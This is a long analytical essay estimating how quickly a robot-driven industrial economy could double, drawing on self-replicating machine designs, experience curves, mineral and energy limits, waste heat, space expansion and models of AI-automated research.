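A commenter on the research note argued that animals grow so fast largely because plants have already done most of the chemistry needed to make tissue. By the commenter's estimate, turning food into tissue takes about 1 megajoule (MJ) per kilogram, while turning rock into machinery takes about 100 MJ. If industrial equipment uses 1 to 10 watts per kilogram of its mass, it needs between four months and three years to put in enough energy to build its own mass in new machinery.

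Duckweed, however, makes its own food and still doubles in a day or two. As a rough estimate, suppose a floating leaf has 30 grams of dry matter per square metre, which holds about 0.5 MJ of chemical energy. If the leaf stores 2% of an average 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, it captures 4 watts per square metre, enough to double its mass in about a day and a half. Duckweed grows fast because it is thin, and Binder's plastic solar film would grow fast for the same reason.

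The commenter answered that duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its other elements from water, whereas a factory has to separate metals from solid rock. That seems right, and it narrows the objection. Machines made mostly of elements found in air and water could perhaps copy themselves in days without ready-made food, but no known organism does so with steel and copper.

### What organisms cannot make

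Binder points out that even the fastest-growing algae cannot supply electricity, support large structures or move energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an industrial economy.

A cell also does all its manufacturing in one tiny space at one temperature. Proteins break down at temperatures far below the melting point of iron, so no organism can run a blast furnace. Industry puts its furnaces in one building and its electronics in another, which allows a far wider range of products but means transporting parts between them.

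Another reader suggested combining the two. Small creatures would multiply as fast as flies, then merge and metamorphose into large working animals that build ordinary factories and mines. Nobody knows whether such creatures are possible. If they are, they would supply labour quickly, but labour is not what limits growth in Binder's calculations, and the factories would still take just as long to copy.

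### Crowding and heat

Bacteria double in minutes only when they have plenty of room. Food enters and heat leaves through surfaces, and a thick pile of cells has little surface area for its mass.

*E. coli* growing in broth releases about 5 MJ of heat for each kilogram of new dry matter. At one doubling every 20 minutes, that is nearly 3 kilowatts per kilogram of dry matter. Since cells are about 70% water, a packed layer one millimetre thick would give off about 0.9 kilowatts per square metre, close to what the midday sun delivers. A layer one metre thick would give off a thousand times as much, and the heat would kill the cells.

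Crowding is mainly an obstacle to copying in minutes or hours, because slower copying releases heat more slowly. If the same cells took a week to double, the metre-thick layer would release less than 2 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Machinery takes more energy per kilogram to build, so it would need thinner layers or pumped coolant.

The commenter who raised this objection thought industry was already heavy enough for crowding to matter, but overestimated how thickly it would cover the Earth. Everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Spread over the whole Earth, it would form a layer closer to a millimetre thick than the centimetre the commenter pictured, so machines have room to spread out for now.

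### Why biology may not be the limit

Wild animals spend much of their energy looking for food, staying warm and avoiding predators. Shulman's example of growth without these burdens is the farmed chicken, which is far bigger than a wild adult within six weeks of hatching. A chick hatches at about 40 grams and can weigh 2.5 kilograms six weeks later, so its mass doubles about once a week. That rate is for one bird on rich feed. A flock grows more slowly because hens do not lay until they are about five months old.

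Shulman notes that plants also lose much of the light they receive during photosynthesis, while solar panels turn tens of per cent of sunlight into electricity. A machine as efficient as a solar panel and as thin as a leaf could in principle grow faster than a plant.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complex organisms double more slowly, so an economy, which is more complex than any organism, might take years to double. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to the difficulty of finding food. People also spend years learning, whereas a computer can copy a trained AI in full.

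This reply deals with food and learning but not with complexity. In Abner and colleagues' model cell, every additional kind of enzyme lengthened the doubling time, and an economy with thousands of kinds of goods could well be slowed in a similar way. Binder's estimate of about a year already includes this slowdown for today's goods, because input-output tables cover every industry. Cutting the doubling time from a year to weeks requires either far fewer kinds of goods or much faster ways of making them.

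### Why small machines work faster

Part of the reason small organisms multiply quickly also applies to machines. A cutting tool that moves at one metre per second crosses a one-metre part in a second and a 20-centimetre part in a fifth of a second. If a workshop shrinks to 1/N of its size in every direction and its tools keep the same speed, each job takes 1/N as long.

Each part then has 1/N³ of its former mass, so the workshop produces 1/N² as much mass per hour. The workshop also has 1/N³ of its former mass, so its output relative to its own mass rises N-fold, and it can copy itself N times as fast. The small machines are under no extra strain, because the forces that accelerate their parts and the cross-section of metal that bears those forces both shrink by a factor of N².

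Some equipment does not scale this way:

- *Ovens and furnaces* have more surface for their volume when they are small, so they lose heat faster.
- *Heat flow* through a part takes 1/N² of the time, which speeds up cooling but makes it harder to keep metal molten.
- *Electric motors* lose force faster than the machine around them needs less of it, so they have to be relatively larger.
- *Chemical reactions*, such as the hardening of concrete, run no faster in a small container.

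Engineers have long considered exploiting this. The physicist Richard Feynman proposed a remote-controlled machine shop that would build a quarter-size copy of itself, which would then build a copy a quarter of its own size (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

A more recent estimate comes from *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a LessWrong post by Carl Feynman, the engineer who calculated that a machine shop staffed by people would take about a year to copy itself. The post describes a metal shed one metre across that weighs about 50 kg. It holds a 30-centimetre two-armed robot, a milling machine, a lathe, a grinder, an oven and other tools, all at about a fifth of normal size.

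The starting figure of a year comes from the prices of machine tools. Feynman subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as a machinist's pay. A professional machinist, when asked, agreed with the result. The robot's tools are a fifth of the size, which cuts the time to a fifth. It never rests, which cuts it to a quarter of that, but it is clumsier than a person, which doubles it again:

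1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

By the same reasoning, a full-size shop run by robots would take 25 weeks to copy itself. Suppose one shed and one shop start together. The shop is 125 times as heavy, but after a year there are about 1,000 sheds with a total weight of 50 tonnes and four shops with a total weight of 25 tonnes. After two years the sheds weigh 50,000 tonnes in total and the shops 100 tonnes. The best plan is therefore to multiply at the smallest practical size and build large machines only at the end.

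The scaling step is fairly solid, at least for cutting and assembling metal. If copying time followed the rule for living things and rose with the fourth root of mass, the shed would take nearly eight weeks instead of five. The allowance for clumsiness is a guess, and robots that still struggle with simple handling might be far slower than half human speed.

Energy is a bigger problem. The shed draws 3 kilowatts continuously, so each copy takes about 9,000 MJ, or nearly 190 MJ per kilogram. Feynman suggests that the sheds could build windmills but has not worked out what tools and materials this would need. If the sheds relied on present-day solar power, with Binder's payback time of 1.6 years, their electricity supply would take at least 13 months to double.

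### Designs for self-copying machines

A machine that builds a copy of itself from a blueprint also has to copy the blueprint. As Scientific American explains, if the blueprint is part of the machine, it seems to need a description of itself, then a description of that description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann, who had earlier worked out the theory of the expanding economy, solved this in the late 1940s. His machine uses the blueprint twice. It first follows the blueprint to build the new machine, then copies the blueprint without interpreting it and gives the new machine the copy. The blueprint therefore never has to describe itself. This showed that self-copying is logically possible, according to IEEE's *Self-replicating Machines*. Cells use DNA in the same two ways.

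Von Neumann's proof concerned patterns on an abstract grid, with an unlimited supply of parts. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, simulated a more mechanical version, in which separate machines built from a small set of blocks do the sorting, copying and building. Freitas and Merkle describe physical examples, including simple devices from the 1950s whose pieces joined into copies, and LEGO robots that researchers have since run to assemble others like themselves. These machines start with finished parts, much as a bacterium in broth starts with finished amino acids.

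The best-known design that starts from raw materials is a lunar factory from a 1980 NASA summer study. It would weigh 100 tonnes, including 12 tonnes of paving robots and 4.4 tonnes of mining robots, and would copy itself in a year. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for nine real or proposed machines and 126 species, and fitted one line to the chart, t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4), where t is the copying time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. The last column below comes from that formula.

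| Design | Mass | Designers' copying time | Time on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lackner and Wendt's "auxons" | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 14 months |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |

Freitas and Merkle describe all three as close to the line. The designs miss it by factors of three to ten, which looks small on a chart that spans nearly 20 orders of magnitude in size. The copying times are the designers' own estimates, since nobody has built any of the three. The chart is therefore weak evidence that machines follow the biological rule, and Freitas and Merkle say that the scaling laws for machines need more study. They conclude that, without nanoscale manufacturing, replicators a metre or more across would probably take months or years to copy themselves.

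Later designs have not settled the question. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) found no earlier concept that engineers could build with current technology, though 3D printing could greatly reduce the equipment a probe has to carry. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) places a self-replicating factory among the asteroids. A commenter who used its figures to estimate doubling times noted that it, like the NASA design, gives little attention to making electronics. This is a serious gap because electronics are the hardest thing for such a factory to make.

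### Closure

Closure is the share of a self-copying system's parts and materials that the system can make without outside supply. Even if it makes 90% of them, its growth soon depends entirely on the supply of the other 10%.

A 100-tonne factory that could copy itself in a month and made 90% of its parts by weight would need 10 tonnes of outside parts for each copy. If suppliers delivered 10,000 tonnes a month, that would be enough for 1,000 copies. One factory would become about 1,000 after ten monthly doublings. From then on, the factories could add only 1,000 a month, however fast they worked, so the next doubling would take one month, the one after that two, and the next four.

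| Share of own parts | Months of monthly doubling | Factories after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 15,000 |
| 99% | 13 | 120,000 |
| 99.9% | 17 | 840,000 |
| 100% | no limit from supply | 17 million |

Cutting the imports tenfold allows only about three more doublings. If the suppliers grow as well, then once the factories use everything the suppliers make, they can grow no faster than the suppliers do. Suppliers that double once a year would eventually limit the factories to one doubling a year, whether closure is 90% or 99.9%.

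Carl Feynman's shed is a case of partial closure. By weight, its inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including all the electronics. Feynman proposes that the sheds eventually build their own steel mills and power supply, so that each new shed needs only a "starter pack" of about one kilogram from outside. At five weeks per doubling, one shed becomes a thousand in a year and a billion in three, which requires a billion packs. Electronics makers already produce more than a billion phones a year, so they might manage that, but a fourth year at the same pace would require a trillion packs.

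Readers of the post objected that the pack's weight understates how much work it takes to make. A kilogram of chips, sensors and cutting tools takes far more work than a kilogram of steel. Making the pack inside the system would require most of the supply chain that the design was meant to avoid, including chip factories that now take years to build.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) met the same problem in planning a lunar industry in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. Nearly full closure is much easier than full closure because chipmaking needs heavy, complicated equipment. But as the industry grew exponentially, launching even the chips alone from Earth would become too expensive within a few decades.

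The paper proposes raising closure over time. The first machines to land would build a second generation cruder than themselves, and later generations would add plastics, circuit boards and then chips. In the paper's most ambitious case, 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes. If that takes about 20 years, the industry doubles about every two years, which is slower than Binder's estimate for industry on Earth.

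Another way to raise closure is to design machines that need fewer materials. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that self-copying machines should use common minerals and favour simplicity over sophistication. This could make copying faster as well as easier, if doubling time rises with the number of different parts. But the machines would be less efficient, and it's unclear how far simplification could go in an economy whose AI workers run on advanced chips.

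Earth's industry as a whole has full closure, because it has no outside supplier. Estimates that cover every industry, like Binder's, are therefore better guides to sustained growth than estimates for a single workshop. A workshop that doubles every five weeks could still matter, since existing industry could supply it for perhaps 20 or 30 doublings, and by then it might be able to make more of its own parts.

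### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is the extreme case of the argument for small machines. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", which *Drexler Smalley Debate* describes as devices that would position atoms and molecules for precisely chosen reactions in almost any environment.

Drexler worked out a factory version in 1992. Molecular machines would sort small organic molecules from a solution and join them into blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Larger arms would join these into bigger blocks, and so on through ten stages. Freitas and Merkle report that the system would weigh about 1 kg and produce about 1 kg of goods an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

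That one-hour copying time assumes a supply of prepared molecules and power. Suppose a kilogram of product takes 20 MJ, a little more than the theoretical minimum for polyethylene. Making it in an hour takes 5.6 kilowatts. Binder's solar film averages 40 watts per square metre, so supplying that power would take 140 square metres of film weighing 14 kg. The film would be 14 times as heavy as the factory and would also have to double every hour. Like the 20 minutes *E. coli* takes in broth, the one-hour figure is the copying time for a single machine supplied with everything it needs.

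Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued that assemblers could not work. He said that an assembler would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once to control a reaction, and that there is no room for that many "fingers". He also said the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which limits them to roughly the range of materials that living things make.

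That last point matters most, and flies differ from factories in the same way. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things quickly and accurately, but only from a narrow set of materials. Dry machines that build with diamond-like solids might make a wider range of products, but nature has no example of one. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay critical of the idea, says that Freitas and Merkle's research group began trying to develop such a method in the early 2000s. It also warns that forces act so differently at this scale that the obstacles may be insurmountable.

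The record so far favours the critics on timing. According to *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would exist within 30 years, and nobody has built one. Missing that date doesn't prove they are impossible, especially since the field has few researchers. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that there are so many possible designs that refuting one is little evidence against the rest. This is a fair reason not to rule out a technology with similar effects, but we can't infer from it how fast that technology would copy itself.

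Freitas and Merkle give a figure of about 1,000 seconds per copy for nanoscale replicators. But on their chart, an assembler they designed would take at least a thousand times as long to copy itself as an organism of the same mass.

### Why storage and distance would still matter

Binder argues that even molecular machines would face the energy and material requirements that dominate the fast solar design. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, and making one means forming bonds of similar strength, so building storage will always take a significant amount of energy. A power line needs enough metal to carry its current, whatever machine makes it. Binder therefore expects an economy that stores power overnight and sends it across a country to still take weeks to double its energy supply.

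This is an engineering judgement, not a physical limit. If every process were at its chemical minimum, the design with 1,000 km power lines would have a payback time of 3.4 days and could double every two and a half days, not counting factories and delays. Molecular machines, if they worked, would be the most likely technology to come near those minimums.

Machines that did all their work where the sunlight fell could copy themselves faster, because they would not need long power lines. The thickness of their solar panels would then limit their speed, and Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. But such machines would also have to find all their materials on site. Duckweed can do this because carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen are available almost anywhere there is air and water. Copper and nickel come from a limited number of ore bodies, so machines that needed much of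 either would have to wait for deliveries.

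## Whether doubling times can shrink before land and materials run out

Machines that double in days would need technology that nobody has yet. Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it, so an industrial base that starts out doubling every year might eventually double every month. But each doubling takes as much land, ore and sunlight as all the earlier ones together, so the economy might fill the Earth before it could grow that fast.

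### How costs fall with experience

An experience curve plots the cost of a product against the total amount of it ever made. The usual reasoning, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) explains, is that making things builds experience, experience leads to improvements, and improvements cut costs. Let k be the number of times that cumulative production has to double for the cost to halve. Forethought collected estimates of k for several sectors:

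| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost (k) |
|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Electrical and other goods | 2–5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The last three rows count doublings of cumulative research spending instead of production, which partly explains why chips look so extreme. One reader of the research note counted chips produced and got a k of about 2. For robots, Forethought found only an investment firm's estimate of a k of 1, and the firm didn't publish the data behind it.

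If all capital becomes cheaper at the same rate, and cheaper capital speeds up growth in proportion, then after n doublings the doubling time is

T = T₀ × 2^(−n/k),

where T₀ is the doubling time at the start. Going from a year to a week means cutting the doubling time 52-fold, or halving it 5.7 times, which takes 5.7 × k doublings.

### How many doublings are left

The world uses about 18 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of power. Binder calculates that the thin solar film designed for fast copying would supply about 6,000 TW if it covered all the land on Earth. That is about 330 times present use, or a little over eight doublings.

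The table shows the effect of eight doublings, starting from a doubling time of one year. The last column uses the delay equation and assumes that new capital always takes six months to start producing, however cheap it becomes.

| k | Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed to go from a year to a week | Doubling time after eight doublings | The same, with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
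| 1 | 50% | 6 | 1.4 days | 5 weeks |
| 3 | 21% | 17 | 8 weeks | 4 months |
| 5 | 13% | 29 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 7% | 57 | 7 months | 8 months |

With the whole economy's k of 3, growth would speed up about sixfold before panels covered the land, shortening the doubling time to about two months. It would fall to a week before then only if k were close to 1 and builders also learned to work much faster.

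Forethought assumes that k lies between 1 and 5. This seems optimistic, because the goods that improve slowest come to dominate the total cost. Suppose goods with a k of 1 make up half the cost of a factory, and goods with a k of 10 make up the other half. After eight doublings, the first half would cost almost nothing, but the second half would still cost 57% as much as before. The doubling time would then be three and a half months, compared with 1.4 days if everything had a k of 1.

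The count of eight is also slightly too high. Cumulative production includes the many machines that have since worn out, so the first doubling of the existing stock less than doubles cumulative production.

But another reader argued that k should be smaller for superintelligent engineers because they would learn more from each factory they built. That is plausible, but all the data on experience curves come from human engineers.

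### Whether experience or time cuts costs

It is also unclear whether production causes the fall in cost. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially with time, at rates that differ between technologies. When production grows exponentially, as it often does, a steady fall with time looks the same as a steady fall with each doubling of production.

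Forecasting tests don't separate the two explanations well either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on production with forecasts based only on time. The errors of the two methods are highly correlated, even though the production forecasts use information about future production and so should do better in principle.

The difference would matter a great deal in an industrial explosion. Suppose production of some good doubled every three years and its cost halved every nine. If production caused the fall in cost, k is 3, and eight doublings in eight years would cut the cost by 84%. If the fall came from research that advances regardless of how much is produced, the same eight years would cut it by only 46%. Most technologies probably improve for both reasons, so the table above gives something close to the fastest acceleration that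 past data support, unless AI also speeds up the research.

### Counting robots instead of energy

Davidson and Hadshar use the same kind of curve and reach a far more dramatic result. They estimate that doubling times could fall below a day before the Earth runs out of room for robots. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Robots would initially double in about a year.
2. People have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered robots that each used 100 watts, like a human body, the Earth could support 100 trillion of them. That is a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings.
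3. If k is 5, the doubling time falls to a few days. If k is 3, it falls to a few hours, and if k is 1, to less than a second.

Almost all of this acceleration comes from the choice of what to count. Robots start from nearly zero, so yearly production could double about 20 times before it matched the steel industry's output by weight. Manufacturers would learn a lot about making robots over those 20 doublings, but very little about digging mines or smelting aluminium. Robots are also such a small part of total output that making them cheaper would barely speed up growth.

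If the limit is a hundred trillion robots using 100 watts each, they would use 10,000 TW in total, which is only nine doublings from the world's present energy consumption.

| k | Doubling time at the limit, counting robots | Doubling time at the limit, counting energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a few days | 3.4 months |
| 3 | a few hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 | less than a second | 16 hours |

Doubling times of less than a day therefore occur only in the most favourable case. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the calculation leaves out factories, other machines and infrastructure, any of which could hold back growth if its costs fell more slowly than those of robots.

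Energy is also an imperfect measure, because some important industries are still small. Solar panels supply roughly 2% of the world's energy, so they could double about 14 times before they covered the land. The past fall in their energy payback time corresponds to a k of about 4. At that rate, 14 more doublings would cut the payback time from a year to about a month, and the energy system could then double about every three weeks at the fastest. A completely new product, like Binder's plastic film, would start its own curve from zero and could improve faster still, but its makers would buy aluminium and plastic from industries that are already large and have fewer doublings left.

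### Copper and other ores

Most metals last for decades in buildings and machines, so nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use. Doubling the world's capital with present methods would therefore take about 800 million tonnes of copper, roughly as much as people have mined in all of history.

Miners work the best deposits first. The average grade of copper ore (the share of the rock that is copper) has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so Binder assumes that mining costs rise in inverse proportion to the grade. On that basis, an economy five times as large as today's would mine ore with 0.25% copper at twice the present cost. An economy ten times as large would mine ore with 0.15% copper at 3.3 times the present cost.

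Rising metal costs hardly affect growth at first. Mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital, and Binder estimates that realistic increases in metal costs over the first several doublings would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 per year. Iron is so plentiful that mining it would cost at most 1.4 times as much in an economy ten times larger. Aluminium is also plentiful, making up about 8% of the Earth's crust.

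But the estimates stop at a tenfold increase, just over three doublings. Below a grade of about 0.1%, most copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals rather than in separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock. Getting them out would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy eight doublings larger that used as much copper for its size as today's would need more than 200 billion tonnes, at least 30 times what geologists think exists in ores, including undiscovered ones.

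Growth beyond the first few doublings therefore requires an economy that uses very little copper. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and most overhead power lines already use it. It has 61% of copper's conductivity and a third of its density, so an equivalent aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area but weighs only half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, which is a modest drawback.

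Some metals are harder to replace. Magnets that work at high temperatures need dysprosium, which occurs mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earth elements, so producers would have to process 50 to 100 tons of material for each ton of dysprosium. A commenter on Binder's series calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. Manufacturers would use less of both metals as prices rose, but electronics makers rely on gold.

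Davidson and Hadshar doubt that resources will stop growth. They point out that shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently or improved mining. They add that the human body is a kind of general-purpose robot made mostly of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, which are plentiful. A reader objected that for most of history, populations grew until they ran short of land, and would have grown much faster with unlimited good land. The past two centuries suggest that engineers can find substitutes when they have decades, but an economy that doubled every few months would have to find them within months.

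### Scarce elements in solar panels

Binder also calculated how much of each element the fast solar system would need. Dividing the world's supplies by those amounts shows how far the system could expand before using up each element. Reserves are deposits that miners could profitably work today, while resources also include poorer and less certain ones.

| Element | Power when reserves run out | Doublings from 18 TW | Power when known resources run out |
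|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 TW | 2 | no estimate |
| Iodine | 70 TW | 2 | more than all land could supply |
| Tin | 480 TW | 5 | no estimate |
| Nickel | 540 TW | 5 | 1,350 TW |
| Copper | 1,100 TW | 6 | 1,700 TW |
| Iron | 3,200 TW | 7 | more than all land could supply |

Caesium and iodine run out first, but they are the least worrying. Only the light-absorbing layer needs caesium, and Binder thinks designs without it should be possible. Producers could extract iodine from brines or seawater at a higher cost. One area of the Pacific seabed holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose nodules, more than all the reserves on land, but nobody had mined the nodules commercially by 2025.

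Binder concludes that copper would begin to limit the system only after panels covered most of the land. The table suggests that the limit would come at well under a third of the land, unless miners also found and used the undiscovered deposits that geologists expect to exist. Including those deposits, there would be about enough copper to cover all land with panels, but none left for other uses. Since aluminium can replace much of that copper, the shortage is more a reason to change the cables and converters than a firm limit on growth.

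### Oil, gas and coal

Unlike metals, fuels are burned when used. Binder estimates that the world has extracted 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could still recover about 1,500 billion. Building the existing capital took about 500 billion barrels. Doubling that capital with the same methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel burned for other purposes in the meantime. A fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion, far more than remains.

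Oil therefore allows one doubling and perhaps part of a second. Natural gas would last for about three doublings, and coal for longer. A reader pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, so running out of oil would not stop machines that run on liquid fuel. The carbon dioxide from burning these fuels would be a more serious problem.

An economy that expected more than a few doublings would have to switch to electricity early. With today's solar technology, that switch slows growth by 40–60%, so the doubling time could get longer for a while.

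### Land

Few people would want solar film over every farm, forest and city. Because growth is exponential, though, using much less land would lose only a few doublings. Covering a tenth of the land, an area somewhat smaller than Russia, would supply about 600 TW and allow five doublings, compared with eight for all of it. With a k of 3, the doubling time would fall from a year to just under four months before that land ran out.

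By the same arithmetic, using more of the Earth's surface would add few doublings. Covering all the oceans with floating panels would allow fewer than two more, and panels that collected twice as much power per square metre would add only one.

Land limits the size of the economy, and only indirectly its speed. An industry already doubling every week could continue until it ran out of land, which would take about two months starting from 18 TW.

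### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface today. Human-emitted greenhouse gases trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat now has little effect on the average global temperature.

One watt per square metre over the whole Earth is about 510 TW, which is almost five doublings from present energy use. To estimate the warming, Balbi and Lingam balance the energy that reaches the surface against the heat that escapes to space. For small amounts of waste heat, this gives

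ΔT / T₀ ≈ Q / ((1 − A) × S),

where ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Each extra watt per square metre therefore warms the planet by about 0.3 °C. Detailed climate simulations give somewhat more. For heating of 1.2 watts per square metre over the United States and western Europe, the simple model predicts 0.36 °C and the simulations 0.44–0.54 °C.

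Nuclear power would reach this limit first. A reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, and the electricity later becomes heat too, so each watt of electricity adds about three watts of heat. Supplying 6,000 TW this way would add about 35 watts per square metre and warm the planet by about 10 °C in the simple model. Fusion plants that drove steam turbines would add a similar amount of heat.

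Solar panels use sunlight that would reach the ground anyway, so they add heat mainly by darkening the surface. If a square metre of bright desert receives an average of 200 watts and reflects 30% of it, a panel that reflects only 10% absorbs 40 watts more than the bare ground. In Binder's design, the panel delivers 40 watts of electricity, so each watt of electricity adds at most one watt of heat, about a third of what nuclear power adds. A panel over dark forest would add much less, because the forest reflects little light.

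If all land were as bright as that desert, covering it with panels would add about 12 watts per square metre and warm the planet by about 3.5 °C. The actual warming would probably be less, because most land is darker and clouds would have blocked some of the reflected light. Panels that reflected the infrared light they could not use would reduce it further. Waste heat from solar power is therefore a serious environmental problem after seven or eight doublings, but it doesn't stop growth much sooner than a shortage of land does.

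Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, or 14 doublings. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that point in 14 years, and one that doubled it every month would take little more than a year.

### What expansion into space would change

Industry could double many more times only by expanding into space. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people now use, and that collecting all the sun's light would multiply that by a further billion.

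The figure for Earth, about 54,000 TW, seems too high because it is more than twice what Binder's film could collect if it covered all land and ocean. But that difference is small next to the billionfold gain in space, which would allow another 30 doublings. With a k of 3, these could shorten the doubling time a thousandfold. Other limits, such as how fast machines can move and materials can react, would stop it from shrinking long before that. Factories in space would also release their heat there.

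Industry in space would start slowly, though. The most ambitious plan for a lunar industry doubles about every two years and depends on chips from Earth. A trip to the asteroids takes months or years, so an economy there would have to make almost everything locally. On Earth, if k is 3 and doublings start at one a year, eight doublings would take only about four years. Space industry would have to become self-sufficient within that time, or growth would pause when the land ran out.

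### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson takes a completely different approach, which ignores machines and resources and looks only at how growth has changed in the past. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides human history into three eras of roughly steady growth:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
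| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 so far |

Each change took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Another change of the same kind would speed up growth by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson concludes that the economy would then double in a week to a month, but dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors shows that the range should be about three weeks to three months.

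Hanson argues that only something that affects the whole economy could cause such a jump, and that machines able to replace human workers are the best candidate. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and could grow a millionfold in the two years after that. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, which Earth could not support if energy use grew in proportion.

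The pattern rests on only two jumps, too few to show how much such jumps vary, so a third could easily be tenfold or a thousandfold. The data are also rough. The growth rate for hunter-gatherers comes from assuming steady growth from about 10,000 early humans to 4 million over two million years. Hanson says the evidence gets more speculative the further back it goes, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore the pattern altogether.

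The extrapolation is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay at a few per cent a year. It provides almost no evidence that the doubling time would be a month rather than a year, because the history of farming doesn't determine how long a robot factory takes to build another one.

### Improving the technology before building

All the estimates based on experience curves assume that engineers learn by expanding production. AI might instead save land by improving the technology first, while industry is still close to its present size. If research cut the starting doubling time from a year to three months, eight doublings with a k of 3 would bring it down to two weeks, compared with eight without that research.

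AI itself will probably improve first. Forethought notes that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double in efficiency. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, whereas millions of robots take years to build.

AI also has far more room to improve without using more land. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could make the same computers about ten trillion times as effective, and that better chip technology could multiply that by a million. Together these amount to more than 60 doublings. The software figure is very uncertain because it comes from comparing AI training with how much a person learns in a lifetime.

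*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating itself. In the model, progress tends to slow as technology advances because ideas become harder to find. Two feedback loops counteract this slowdown. Better technology in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. If the two loops together are stronger than the slowdown, growth accelerates without limit. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

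The result suggests that strong acceleration could start with very little automation outside software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, which exists whenever AI speeds up AI research, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would speed up even with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. A shortage of people, computers or data could break the loop, although higher output might pay for more computers and data.

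Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that adding researchers can speed up progress only so much, because two teams that do the same work produce only one useful result and many steps have to wait for earlier ones. Most models of AI-driven growth leave this out and assume that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress at once. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity will not double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process.

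Progress then depends on how quickly people or AIs get better at dividing research into parts that can run in parallel. Trammell describes three cases. If this ability improves as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves even more slowly, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

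This constraint seems especially important for physical industry. Suppose each round of designing, building and testing a factory takes three months and cuts costs by 10%. Halving the cost would then take nearly seven rounds, or about 20 months, and shortening the doubling time from a year to a week would take more than nine years. Accurate simulations could replace many of the physical tests, and AI might find larger improvements in each round. But researchers would still have to build real machines to check which simulations are accurate.

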